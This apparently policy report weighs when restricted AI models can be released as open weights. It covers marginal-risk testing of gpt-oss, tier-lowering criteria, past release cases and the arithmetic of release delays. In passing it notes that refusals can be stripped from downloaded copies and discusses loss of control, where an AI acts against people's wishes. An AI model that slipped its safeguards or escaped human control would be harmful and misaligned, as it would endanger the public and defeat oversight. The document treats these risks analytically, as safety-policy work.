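OpenAI ran a comparison of this kind before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) ran worst-case tests on the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, in biology and hacking. They compared it with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

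The biology results below are for the strengthened version of gpt-oss. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run the last group of tests.

| Test | What it measures | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Unwritten laboratory know-how | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
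| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explaining what went wrong in experiments | Worse | Significantly better |
| Four SecureBio tests | Virology and other biology | About equal on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management of Open-Weight* (2026) reports that the best open-weight and closed models all scored within five points of the estimate for human experts on Tacit Knowledge. The scores of gpt-oss and its rivals did differ on TroubleshootingBench, which uses experimental protocols that are not available online. An assessor who had used only Tacit Knowledge might have concluded that gpt-oss added nothing.

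In tests of hacking ability, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss only with o3. Every version of gpt-oss scored lower than o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. These results suggested that gpt-oss was not yet very dangerous as a hacking tool, but they did not measure its marginal risk, because the tests did not compare it with the open-weight models that people could already download.

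Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not substantially advance what was possible. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish them. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the testing method but did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

The study by Wallace and colleagues probably overstated gpt-oss's lead over other open-weight models. They strengthened gpt-oss but not the other models, so they underestimated what a determined misuser could get from those models. When they tested gpt-oss as released and without web browsing, another open-weight model already did as well or nearly as well on most of the biology tests.

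Another omission could have made the marginal risk look too low. The study compared only test scores, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that models can also differ in how easy they are to run or adapt. Commey notes that the larger gpt-oss model runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. It may therefore have attracted people who could not run a bigger rival. In the water company example, this would mean comparing h with p without counting the newcomers.

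### Criteria for lowering a tier

A developer or regulator could use four criteria to decide whether to publish a restricted model:

1. An open-weight rival does as well on the hazardous tasks that led to the restriction.
2. The rival still does as well under worst-case testing.
3. The people who might misuse the restricted model can actually obtain and run the rival.
4. The benefits of wider access justify the remaining risk.

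**Parity on hazardous tasks.** A general capability index can't show whether an open model is as dangerous as a restricted one. Commey points out that a model may be an adequate substitute for finding flaws but not for breaking into a network on its own. GLM-5.3, for example, is close to Mythos Preview at building exploits but hasn't been shown to match it in long attacks on networks. If a developer restricted a model because of several hazards, an open model should match it on all of them to count as comparable.

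The lack of a statistically significant difference between two models' results does not prove that the models are equally capable. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in about 12% of attempts and Mythos Preview in about 14%. Even if every attempt were independent, Mythos Preview's true success rate could plausibly be about six percentage points higher than GLM-5.3's. A rule should therefore set the largest acceptable difference, and reviewers should lower the tier only if the results rule out a larger one.

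A model should also be compared with other open-weight models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3. They suggest lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier, but these could miss a large marginal risk. Kimi K3 was far behind the closed frontier at hacking but ahead of GLM-5.2, so its release could give attackers abilities they could not previously download.

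Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced person could get it to do after modifying it. Two models with equal scores at release may differ in capability once modified. Ideally, reviewers would strengthen both models in the same way, but this is expensive, and Wallace and colleagues lacked the capacity to do it for every rival model.

Reviewers can save work by strengthening only the restricted model and testing the rival as released. If the rival still does as well, they can be fairly confident that the two models are comparable. Strengthening only the rival could make a dangerous release look safe.

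Williams and colleagues warn that companies struggle to judge a competitor's model and that commercial pressure may bias their judgment. An open-weight rival is easier to judge than a closed one because independent reviewers can download and test it. Their independence matters because a developer may profit from either restricting or releasing its own model. Commey notes that restriction protects subscription revenue, while release can attract users and undercut a competitor.

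A rival model counts as available only once people can download its weights, and reviewers also have to ask who can run it. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources like those of an AI developer. A model that needs 64 processors may be usable by a professional team but not by a skilled developer with one machine.

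That difference can shrink after a release, because a professional team can modify a model and publish a version that ordinary users can run without doing the difficult work themselves. Reviewers may therefore need to check availability again some months after the rival model appears.

A comparable open model reduces the benefits of releasing a restricted model as well as the risks. If Plover is as good as Heron, the small water company can download Plover instead. Hugging Face, for example, could investigate the July attack without the release of a restricted model, because the open-weight GLM-5.2 was good enough to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker.

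Publishing an equal model therefore mainly helps honest users who can't use the rival, for example because they lack the hardware or because a law or contract prevents it. The release is easier to justify if there are many such users and few misusers in the same position. Commey argues that this can happen when well-resourced attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do.

For an attacker who already has an adequate substitute, Commey derives a simple test. Publishing the model with its safeguards is better than keeping it under control if

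Δb + Δh − Δm > ρ × ΔI

Here Δh is the harm that defenders would prevent each year with the model, and Δb is the yearly value of other benefits. Δm is the yearly harm from additional casual misuse. ΔI is the one-time loss from being unable to take the model back, and the discount rate ρ converts it into a yearly loss.

Commey also compared release policies across 2,048 combinations of assumed values. Controlled access was the best policy in 2.5% of cases when casual misuse was lowest and in 38.2% when it was highest. How quickly sophisticated attackers found substitutes made less difference. Controlled access was best in 25.3% of cases when they were slowest and in 12.9% when they were fastest. These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. Still, they are a reason for reviewers to estimate how many casual misusers a release would attract, even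 if states and criminal groups already have a substitute.

If a model meets only some of the criteria, the developer can widen access without publishing the weights. For instance, Heron's developer could give the weights to water companies that can't run Plover.

### Accidents and loss of control

The criteria above concern deliberate misuse. A malicious user who switches to an equally capable model adds no new attack, but accidents can increase with the number of people using a faulty model. Williams and colleagues cite bad health advice and harm to users' mental health as examples. If Heron and Plover are equally likely to cause such harm, publishing Heron adds harm when it attracts new users, but not when people merely switch from Plover.

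Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against people's wishes and they can't stop it, may also become more likely with each release. Williams and colleagues imagine a model with a 1% chance of causing such an event, and say that a second model of the same kind could double the probability. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of n models causes an event is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

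This gives 1.99% for two models and about 9.6% for ten. The true probability could be lower if similar models tend to fail in the same circumstances, or higher if they interact, for example by exchanging code or reinforcing each other's harmful behaviour. The 1% figure is hypothetical, and Williams and colleagues do not estimate the real risk.

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open-weight release makes it worse than closed release does, though they would add it if such evidence appeared. But they compare two ways of releasing a model and do not address whether each additional model increases the total risk. Kapoor and colleagues also exclude AI takeover scenarios, and Wallace and colleagues did not test gpt-oss for the ability to improve itself. None of these studies can therefore show that a release is safe with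 respect to loss of control.

Publishing the weights also makes accidents harder to correct. Tse and colleagues note that people can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they adapt it for harmless purposes. Heron's developer can contact all thirty approved holders about a fault, but it could not contact everyone who downloaded a public copy, whether or not Plover existed.

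## What happened when restricted models were overtaken in the past?

In four cases between 2019 and 2024, a developer loosened a restriction within three months of a comparable open-weight model's release. In three of the four, the developer had announced or begun the loosening before the rival model arrived, so the timing does not show that the rivals forced the change. GPT-2 was the only case in which the developer, OpenAI, eventually let everyone download the restricted weights. In 2026 Anthropic widened access to its Mythos-class models before any open-weight model had caught up.

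### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The largest of its four versions had 1.5 billion parameters and could write several coherent paragraphs on a given topic. OpenAI published only the smallest, with 124 million parameters, and withheld the larger models, the training code and the training data. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam and abuse.

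OpenAI expected other organisations to reproduce the work before long, and acknowledged that some researchers already could. It hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give the field time for a debate. It also promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months.

In May, OpenAI published the next version, with about 355 million parameters, and shared the two larger ones with outside partners. One reason was that many others could already train a similarly capable model, which OpenAI called the "evolving replication landscape". No other developer in these cases said as plainly that outside progress had affected a release. OpenAI also considered how easily people could use each version, what misuse it had seen, and the demand for good uses.

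OpenAI then released the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in August. By then it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though nobody had published a full-size model. OpenAI planned to release its own full-size model in a few months unless a partner's findings or malicious use of the August model changed its mind.

Later that month, a team at Brown University published the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that two master's students with no experience in language modelling could reproduce many of OpenAI's results. The team adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and estimated that training cost about $50,000 in rented computing. Their copy predicted text about as well as the original on most test datasets. They argued that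 a very large number of people could do the same, and that defenders needed such models to detect machine-written text.

Copying GPT-2 still took effort. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who made his own replica that year, complained in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* of undocumented problems with Google's AI chips that he could solve only by trial and error. He had meant to publish the replica but changed his mind after talking to other researchers, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019).

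OpenAI published the full model on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). Its main reasons were that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse and that the last increase in size added little. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the May version. OpenAI said the small increase over the August version made it more inclined to release the full model. It was comparing each model with its own previous release, so each stage made the next one look less risky.

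The other evidence was mixed. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremist groups could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. OpenAI released the full model anyway because, as far as it could tell, people were not misusing GPT-2 in practice. Solaiman and colleagues had monitored online forums and found people with little technical understanding discussing misuse, but nobody writing code for it. They could not observe states or sophisticated criminals in the same way.

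Replication clearly influenced the May release, but the Brown copy's effect on the date of the final release is much less clear. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that "security through obscurity" could no longer work, because motivated people could replicate the model whatever OpenAI did. But OpenAI did not hurry. It noted in November that other developers had released larger language models since August, and said it had kept to its original plan in order to give the field a complete example of a staged release. Looking back on the decision in a 2024 submission to the US government, OpenAI attributed its confidence to the absence of significant misuse and did not mention the copies.

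OpenAI also had trouble finding out how close its rivals were. Before the February announcement, it did not know whether or how soon other laboratories would publish something similar, and afterwards it mostly failed to learn how far replication efforts had progressed. The Brown team tried several times to reach GPT-2's developers with technical questions, without success. A developer can observe exactly when a rival publishes, but it often has to guess the date if it needs to plan ahead.

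### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion in 2022

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, on 6 April 2022. It was worried about sexual, violent and deceptive images, so it restricted access to the service. It kept the weights private throughout. At first it let in 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users. It capped the whole preview, staff included, at 400 people so that reviewers could look at the images and study possible misuse, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Why is OpenAI slow in releasing its innovation to public*.

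OpenAI then let people in gradually:

- On 18 May it began to admit up to 1,000 people a week from a waiting list.
- On 20 July it began inviting a million people and selling extra credits, at $15 for 115 requests, as OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) describes.
- On 28 September it abolished the waiting list.

OpenAI based its May decision on experience with the first three million images. Jang (2022), in *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, reported that OpenAI's systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of downloaded or publicly shared images as possible rule violations, and that human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those. That is fewer than two confirmed violations per 10,000 such images. The figure excludes violations that the systems missed, and the first users were people OpenAI trusted, so it was a poor guide to how a million users it didn't know would behave. OpenAI planned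 to admit users faster as it gained confidence in its safeguards.

The open rival was Stable Diffusion, from the London start-up Stability AI. The company offered the weights to about 1,000 researchers on 10 August and published them for everyone on 22 August, according to ActuIA. In *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (2022), the programmer Simon Willison thought the model similar to DALL-E, except that its developers had "released the whole thing". It ran on a good home graphics card. Stability AI included a filter for unwanted images, but users could readily adjust it, according to the company's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*.

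Stable Diffusion was itself restricted at first. The leak described by Solaiman disrupted Stability's staged release, although the company had already said in its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* that it was working towards a public release soon. The restriction lasted less than two weeks, which left little time for anyone to prepare.

OpenAI opened DALL-E 2 to everyone 37 days after Stable Diffusion's public release. In *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), OpenAI attributed the decision to better safeguards and did not mention Stable Diffusion. It said it had made its filters better at rejecting violent, sexual and other prohibited requests and had built new ways to detect and stop misuse.

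Competition may still have played a part. Latent Space's *How Open Source is eating AI*, an essay from that autumn, describes how improvements by outside programmers had put Stable Diffusion far ahead of DALL-E in public attention and number of applications. OpenAI sold image credits, so it had a reason to respond. But it had been widening access since May, and by July it had committed to a million invitations. If Stable Diffusion had any effect, it probably brought forward a step that OpenAI was going to take anyway.

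OpenAI strengthened DALL-E 2's filters while admitting more people, and it did not release the weights. Stable Diffusion had looser safeguards, so people could use it to make pictures that DALL-E 2 refused to make. DALL-E 2's filters now did less to prevent such pictures from being made, but OpenAI still had reason to keep them because customers and regulators would hold it responsible for what its own service produced.

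### LLaMA in 2023

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters. It gave the weights only to researchers who applied, for non-commercial use, and said this was to prevent misuse. On 3 March someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan.

This case differs from the others because the first "comparable open model" was a leaked copy of LLaMA itself. The copy was the same file, so nobody had to check whether it matched the original on hazardous tasks or under worst-case testing. Misusers could get it without applying, so the approval process did almost nothing to stop people willing to break rules. It still restricted everyone else, and companies that respected Meta's licence could not build products on the model.

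Lawful substitutes for LLaMA took longer to appear. In early May, the American company MosaicML published MPT-7B, a model licensed for commercial use that MosaicML said was as good as the smallest LLaMA. In late May, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi published Falcon-40B, which ranked above the largest LLaMA on Hugging Face's leaderboard of general ability, although people disputed how the leaderboard had scored LLaMA.

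Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July. It was free for research and most commercial uses, though applicants still had to accept Meta's terms and wait for approval. Meta argued that openness would encourage innovation and let more people find and fix the model's problems. It did not present the decision as a response to the leak. Two US senators had written to Meta in June to criticise its handling of the first model, so political pressure, if anything, favoured more caution.

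In July, Meta released a better model, Llama 2, under looser terms, but kept the restriction on the original LLaMA weights. It had started training Llama 2 in January, before announcing the first LLaMA, so neither the leak nor the rivals can explain why Llama 2 existed. They could have influenced its licence, which Meta only had to settle by the release. The order of events leaves more room for an effect here than in the other three cases, because Meta had not publicly promised a wider release before the leak.

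Unlike OpenAI, Meta also had a commercial reason to release its model weights. It earned its money from advertising, so it did not depend on selling access to a language model. If outside developers built their tools around Llama, Meta would benefit from their work, and its competitors would find it harder to charge for their own models.

### AlphaFold 3 in 2024

Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs presented AlphaFold 3 on 8 May 2024. The model predicts the shapes that proteins form together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Scientists could not download the code or the weights. They could use the model only through a website, for non-commercial work, with a daily limit and a fixed list of small molecules. DeepMind wanted to give scientists broad access without undermining Isomorphic's drug-design business. The ban on commercial use and the limits on drug-like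 molecules mainly protected that business, although biosecurity also came up in the debate.

Many scientists objected that they could not check the published results without the code. Within days, and before any rival had appeared, DeepMind promised to release the code and weights for academic use within six months.

The start-up Chai Discovery published the weights of Chai-1 on 9 September. On a standard test of how accurately a model places small molecules in proteins, Chai-1 succeeded in 77% of cases and AlphaFold 3 in 76%. On 11 November, almost exactly when it had promised, DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code and began offering the weights to academics who applied.

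Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1 on 17 November, six days after DeepMind relaxed its restrictions and too late to influence that decision. They claimed it was as accurate as AlphaFold 3 and let anyone use it, including companies. DeepMind still did not offer AlphaFold 3's weights to drug companies, even though they could now download a comparable model. The remaining restriction had lost most of its safety purpose, but it still protected Isomorphic by keeping competitors from using AlphaFold 3.

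AlphaFold 3 therefore moved down one tier, from being available only as a service to having its weights shared with approved holders. The best explanation is the complaints in May. Someone who knew only that Chai-1 came out in September and the AlphaFold 3 weights in November would probably credit Chai-1 by mistake.

### Mythos-class models in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to selected partners because it could find and exploit software flaws. In June, Anthropic made Fable 5, a model of the same class, generally available to customers. It offered both models as services and did not release their weights.

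No open-weight model came close to Mythos Preview until Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August. Anthropic was therefore not reacting to an open-weight equal, though it may have been thinking about the rivals it expected within a year.

New safeguards are a better explanation. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so most customers got a very capable general model without full use of the hacking skill that had led to the restriction. In that sense, Anthropic relaxed the restriction less than the change from "selected partners" to "everyone" suggests. The filters made a general release less risky, but they don't fully explain its timing, because Anthropic also stood to earn far more from general customers than from a small group of partners.

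The same reasoning can't justify publishing weights, because a downloaded copy doesn't include the developer's filters. OpenAI made this distinction in 2020, when it chose to offer GPT-3 only as a service. According to its 2024 submission, it said that a service "allows us to more easily respond to misuse" and that it could widen access over time. It also said that selling access would help pay for its research. Better safeguards can let a developer relax restrictions on a service considerably without weakening the case for withholding the weights.

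### Did the open rivals cause the changes?

The table gives the dates, using Falcon-40B as the comparable model for LLaMA. Counting from the leak instead gives a first interval of one week and a second of four and a half months.

| Restricted model | Restriction began | Comparable open model | Months until it appeared | What the developer relaxed, and when | Months from open model to relaxation |
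|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (largest version) | 14 February 2019 | OpenGPT-2, late August 2019 | About 6 | Published the weights, 5 November 2019 | About 2.5 |
| DALL-E 2 | 6 April 2022 | Stable Diffusion, 22 August 2022 | 4.5 | Opened the service to all, 28 September 2022 | 1.2 |
| LLaMA | 24 February 2023 | Falcon-40B, late May 2023 | About 3 | Released a successor on looser terms, 18 July 2023 | Just under 2 |
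| AlphaFold 3 | 8 May 2024 | Chai-1, 9 September 2024 | 4 | Gave weights to approved academics, 11 November 2024 | 2 |
| Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | GLM-5.3, late August 2026 | Just under 5 | Opened a filtered service to all, June 2026 | Relaxed about 2 months earlier |

The fourth column is fairly consistent, at three to six months, but it isn't a reliable guide to how long a restricted model typically has, because the table lists only famous cases in which somebody caught up quickly. "Comparable" also means something different in each row. The Brown team compared how well two models predicted text, and Chai Discovery compared how well two models placed molecules. A decision about marginal risk would require strengthening the hazardous skills of both models and comparing the results, which nobody did in these cases.

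The last column is even harder to interpret. In the first four rows, developers relaxed restrictions soon after a rival appeared. This would happen if rivals drove the decisions, but also if developers relaxed most restrictions within a year anyway, because rivals tend to arrive within the same year. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to check whether developers relaxed restrictions as quickly on models that no open rival matched. Mythos Preview was such a model in June, and Anthropic relaxed its restrictions as quickly.

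Other developers kept their restrictions after an open rival appeared. BigScience published the weights of BLOOM, a model about as large as GPT-3, in 2022, but OpenAI did not publish GPT-3's weights in response. AlphaFold 3 likewise stayed closed to companies after the open model Boltz-1 was released. A developer with a commercial reason to keep its weights private can ignore an open rival indefinitely if no rule requires it to reconsider.

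The developers' stated reasons are somewhat better evidence than the dates, though companies choose which reasons to publish. OpenAI cited replication when it released the second version of GPT-2 and better safeguards when it released DALL-E 2. Meta cited the benefits of openness, and DeepMind was keeping a promise. A company has little reason to announce that it is giving in to a competitor, so its failure to mention rivals is only weak evidence that they had no influence. Still, OpenAI and DeepMind made plans public before the rivals appeared, and those plans are hard to explain as responses to those rivals.

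The stakes were also lower than in the cases that matter most for restricted tiers. OpenAI worried that GPT-2 would be used for fake news and spam, and DALL-E 2 for harmful pictures. Relaxing restrictions too early or too late had limited consequences, and OpenAI could watch for misuse in between. Its lack of evidence of misuse was reassuring because abuse of such a model would probably show up on public forums as many small incidents. The same lack of evidence would be much less reassuring for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, since a single undetected misuser might be enough to cause serious harm.

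The cases do give some support to the narrower claim that staged release mainly holds back people with few or moderate skills and resources. Solaiman and colleagues expected this because well-resourced groups could build their own version. With GPT-2, the Brown team needed $50,000 and some persistence to build a copy, while a casual spammer had to wait until somebody published the weights. That wait ended in August, when the Brown team published its copy, more than two months before OpenAI's final release.

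## How long should a public release be delayed, and what does the delay buy?

A delay keeps a dangerous capability from most people who would misuse it only until somebody else publishes a comparable model. In hacking, open-weight models have trailed closed ones by roughly four to seven months. A developer that waits three months therefore gives attackers the capability sooner than they would have got it elsewhere. One that waits a year keeps its model restricted for at least five months after people can download a comparable one.

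The benefit of the delay depends on how defenders use it. Software makers can fix many flaws within a few months, but defences against a new pathogen may take years. None of the lag estimates covers biology, so nobody knows how much time there is to build those defences.

### Three ways to set the date

Under a fixed clock, a developer publishes weights a set time after a model enters service. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a short clock for small stand-ins that they call analog models. Any laboratory that deploys a frontier model would have to publish a smaller version within one to three months. The small model would learn from the large model's training data and answers, but it would have only 0.5% to 5% as many parameters, or 5 to 50 billion for a trillion-parameter model. Researchers could use the small model to develop safety methods that also work on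 the large one, whose weights would stay private.

The interval gives the laboratory time to look for dangerous behaviour and add safeguards. It also gets the small model to researchers early enough to help them oversee the large one. Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog model with 8 billion parameters would cost about $93,000, roughly 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model.

Their case that these releases would be safe is weaker. They argue that analog models would lack the large model's full abilities, which would limit misuse. But they also say developers can compress very large models with less than a 2% loss in capability. If a small model kept that much of the large one's hacking skill, one to three months would be a short wait.

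The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, an October 2026 memo by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, proposes a release schedule for more capable models. American AI companies want Congress to protect them from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, so they can work together against security threats and the copying of their models. In exchange, Gupta and his co-authors would have the companies publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation. A model that failed its evaluation would presumably miss its release date.

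The schedule is mainly meant to help American models compete. American companies now publish weights when they choose, so programmers who want to plan ahead often build on Chinese models. Gupta and his co-authors want releases strong enough to beat the Chinese models, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the companies' intellectual property. They admit that few models may meet all three conditions.

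An American open-weight model can beat the best Chinese one only if it comes out before Chinese developers match it, so the delay has to be shorter than the time they need to catch up. Each release that succeeds would make the best available open-weight model more capable. That may do little harm if the improvement is in translation, but it matters if the improvement is in hacking.

A trigger instead ends the restriction when a stated event happens, such as the arrival of a comparable open model. The American start-up Thinking Machines applied a similar test in July 2026, when it published the weights of its first model, Inkling. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that the company mainly wanted to know whether Inkling would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. The company ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and trained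 versions of the model to comply with harmful requests. Even these versions remained comparable to existing open-weight models on hazardous tasks, so the company saw no need for a delay.

If a restriction ends when another developer releases a comparable open-weight model, the delay matches the actual lag and nobody has to predict it. But somebody has to judge when two models are comparable, and the restriction never ends if no rival appears. If every developer waited for another to publish first, the best open-weight models would stop improving.

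For more capable models, Thinking Machines proposes widening access in stages as evidence comes in:

- Selected defenders use the model through a service, so that they can find weaknesses and patch systems.
- Vetted defenders retrain a copy on the company's servers to build their own defensive tools. The company can still monitor them and cut them off.
- Vetted safety researchers study the model's inner workings.
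- The public uses the model through a monitored service, which shows the company how people try to misuse it.
- The company publishes the weights if the evidence supports it.

Thinking Machines would move to each wider stage of access, including publication, only when it had learned enough about the model and about society's defences. It also wants the stages to move fast enough that what defenders learn is still useful. With a lag of four to seven months, the four stages before publication would have to average between one month and seven weeks each to finish before a rival arrived. The company hasn't yet decided what evidence would justify each step or how to measure whether defences are ready, so for now a stage can last as long as the company likes.

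### The arithmetic of delay and lag

Let D be the delay before a developer publishes a closed model's weights, and let L be the lag before someone else publishes a comparable model. Both run from the day the closed model enters service. The restriction comes before any comparable open model for

min(D, L)

which is the shorter of the two. If D is shorter, publication moves the open frontier forward by L − D. If L is shorter, the restriction continues for D − L after the rival arrives.

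| Delay | A rival takes 4 months | A rival takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Open frontier moves forward by 1 month | Open frontier moves forward by 4 months |
| 6 months | Restriction outlasts the rival's arrival by 2 months | Open frontier moves forward by 1 month |
| 12 months | Restriction outlasts the rival's arrival by 8 months | Restriction outlasts the rival's arrival by 5 months |

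A developer that sets a clock in January can't know which column it is in. Suppose a rival is equally likely to take 4, 5, 6 or 7 months. The average time before anyone can download a comparable model is then:

| Delay in months | Average time without a comparable open model, in months |
|---|---|
| 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 4.75 |
| 6 | 5.25 |
| 7 | 5.5 |
| 12 | 5.5 |

An extra month of delay adds protection only if no rival model has arrived yet. Extending the delay from five months to six adds half a month of protection on average, because a rival has arrived by month five in half of the cases. Honest users wait the full extra month either way. Delaying beyond month seven makes them wait longer without adding protection.

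The range of four to seven months comes from hacking tests, and other estimates are close. In September, Mozilla put the gap between leading American closed models and open-weight ones at just over four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes a gap of about six months that has held for several years. If closed models suddenly jumped ahead, open-weight models could take much longer to catch up, and a longer delay would then be worth more.

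The effect is larger if every closed developer has to follow the same three-month schedule. The open frontier would stay about three months behind, so defenders would get about three months' warning of each new capability instead of four to seven. The warning could shrink further because developers learn from one another's published models. Thinking Machines used data generated by Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 in the last phase of Inkling's training, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

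A rule can also combine a fixed delay with a trigger. Suppose a developer promises to publish a model's weights after six months or when a rival releases a comparable open-weight model, whichever is later. If the rival takes four months, the developer publishes at six, and if the rival takes seven, the developer publishes at seven. This rule never advances the open frontier, but the delay could last indefinitely if no rival catches up. Under "whichever is earlier", the developer publishes at four months in the first case and six in the second. The delay then can't exceed six months, but in the second case attackers get a model this capable a month sooner than they would have from the rival.

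### How long developers have actually waited

Recent safety delays have usually lasted two or three weeks, much less than the nine months of GPT-2's staged release.

| Model | First shown or planned | Weights published | Wait | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | August 2024 | August 2025 | About 12 months | Commercial |
| gpt-oss | Planned for mid-July 2025 | 5 August 2025 | About 3 weeks | Safety tests |
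| Inkling-Small | 15 July 2026 | By 31 July 2026 | At most 16 days | Testing |
| Kimi K3 | Mid-July 2026 | Due 27 July 2026, public by September | Under 2 weeks planned | Unclear |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | Late August 2026 | About 2 weeks | Safety work |
| Mistral Large 4 | 6 October 2026 | 29 October 2026 | 23 days | Security tests and further training |

OpenAI postponed gpt-oss twice in 2025. In June its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the researchers had done something unexpected and needed more time. On 11 July he announced a second delay, with no new date, for additional safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. He pointed out that the company couldn't take the weights back once they were out. OpenAI published them on 5 August.

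The wait for Grok 2, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was much longer and had little to do with safety. In February 2025 Musk said that xAI would open each model once its successor was fully out, and he expected to open Grok 2 within a few months. This release also had a trigger, but it was xAI's own product launch. xAI published the weights six months after Musk's statement, when it had a newer model to sell.

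Thinking Machines held back the weights of Inkling-Small, a lighter version of Inkling, because it was still testing the model. It promised to publish them "once that work is complete" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Inkling*) and had done so by the end of July.

Moonshot's motive for holding back Kimi K3's weights is less clear. Forkast's *25 tech giants defend open weight AI* reports that the company first offered the model as a service and scheduled the weights for release on 27 July, three days after an industry letter. The British and American institutes used the interval for their joint tests, but neither could stop a Chinese company from publishing. By September, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) listed Kimi K3 among the available open-weight models.

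Mistral, a French developer, had both safety and commercial reasons to delay releasing the weights of Mistral Large 4. It previewed the model as a service on 6 October and promised the weights for 27 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead*). Between those dates, security experts and government authorities were to test a version with fewer restrictions (Cybernews, *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models*). Mistral published the weights two days late (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

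Mistral also kept training the model during those three weeks. Its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, rose from 28% to 41%, so anyone who tested only the October preview tested a weaker model than the public received. Mistral reports that the final version refuses about 97% of malicious hacking requests, up from about 95% for the preview, but people can remove refusals from a downloaded copy. If a delay is meant for safety testing, reviewers need enough time with the final weights.

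Delaying Large 4's release longer might not have achieved much. On an index that measures how well models find, reproduce and patch software flaws, Large 4 scored 51%, while two other open-weight models scored 56% and 57%. The index doesn't cover attacks on whole networks, so it doesn't show whether Large 4 added risk there.

Developers can also profit from offering a model as a service first, because no one else can sell it during those few weeks. Once the weights are public, any company with enough servers can offer the same model, and the Manhattan Institute memo notes that competition among hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing. A delay described as a safety measure may therefore also have a commercial purpose.

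One way to tell them apart is to ask whether a bad test result could have stopped the release. A developer makes a safety commitment that others can check when it names the tests and the results that would change its decision, whereas promising only to release the weights "after testing" commits it to very little.

The developers in the table usually released their weights close to the promised date. But the table includes only models whose weights eventually came out, so it can't show how often developers break such promises.

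### What has to happen during the delay

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner called the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

Toner was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI away from malicious users through controls on chips, weights and model behaviour. She doubts that this can work for long, because although the cost of training the best model keeps rising, the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly once somebody has reached it. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, so controls become more invasive until anyone with a large enough plot of land is under suspicion. She still supports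 modest delays because they lengthen the buffer.

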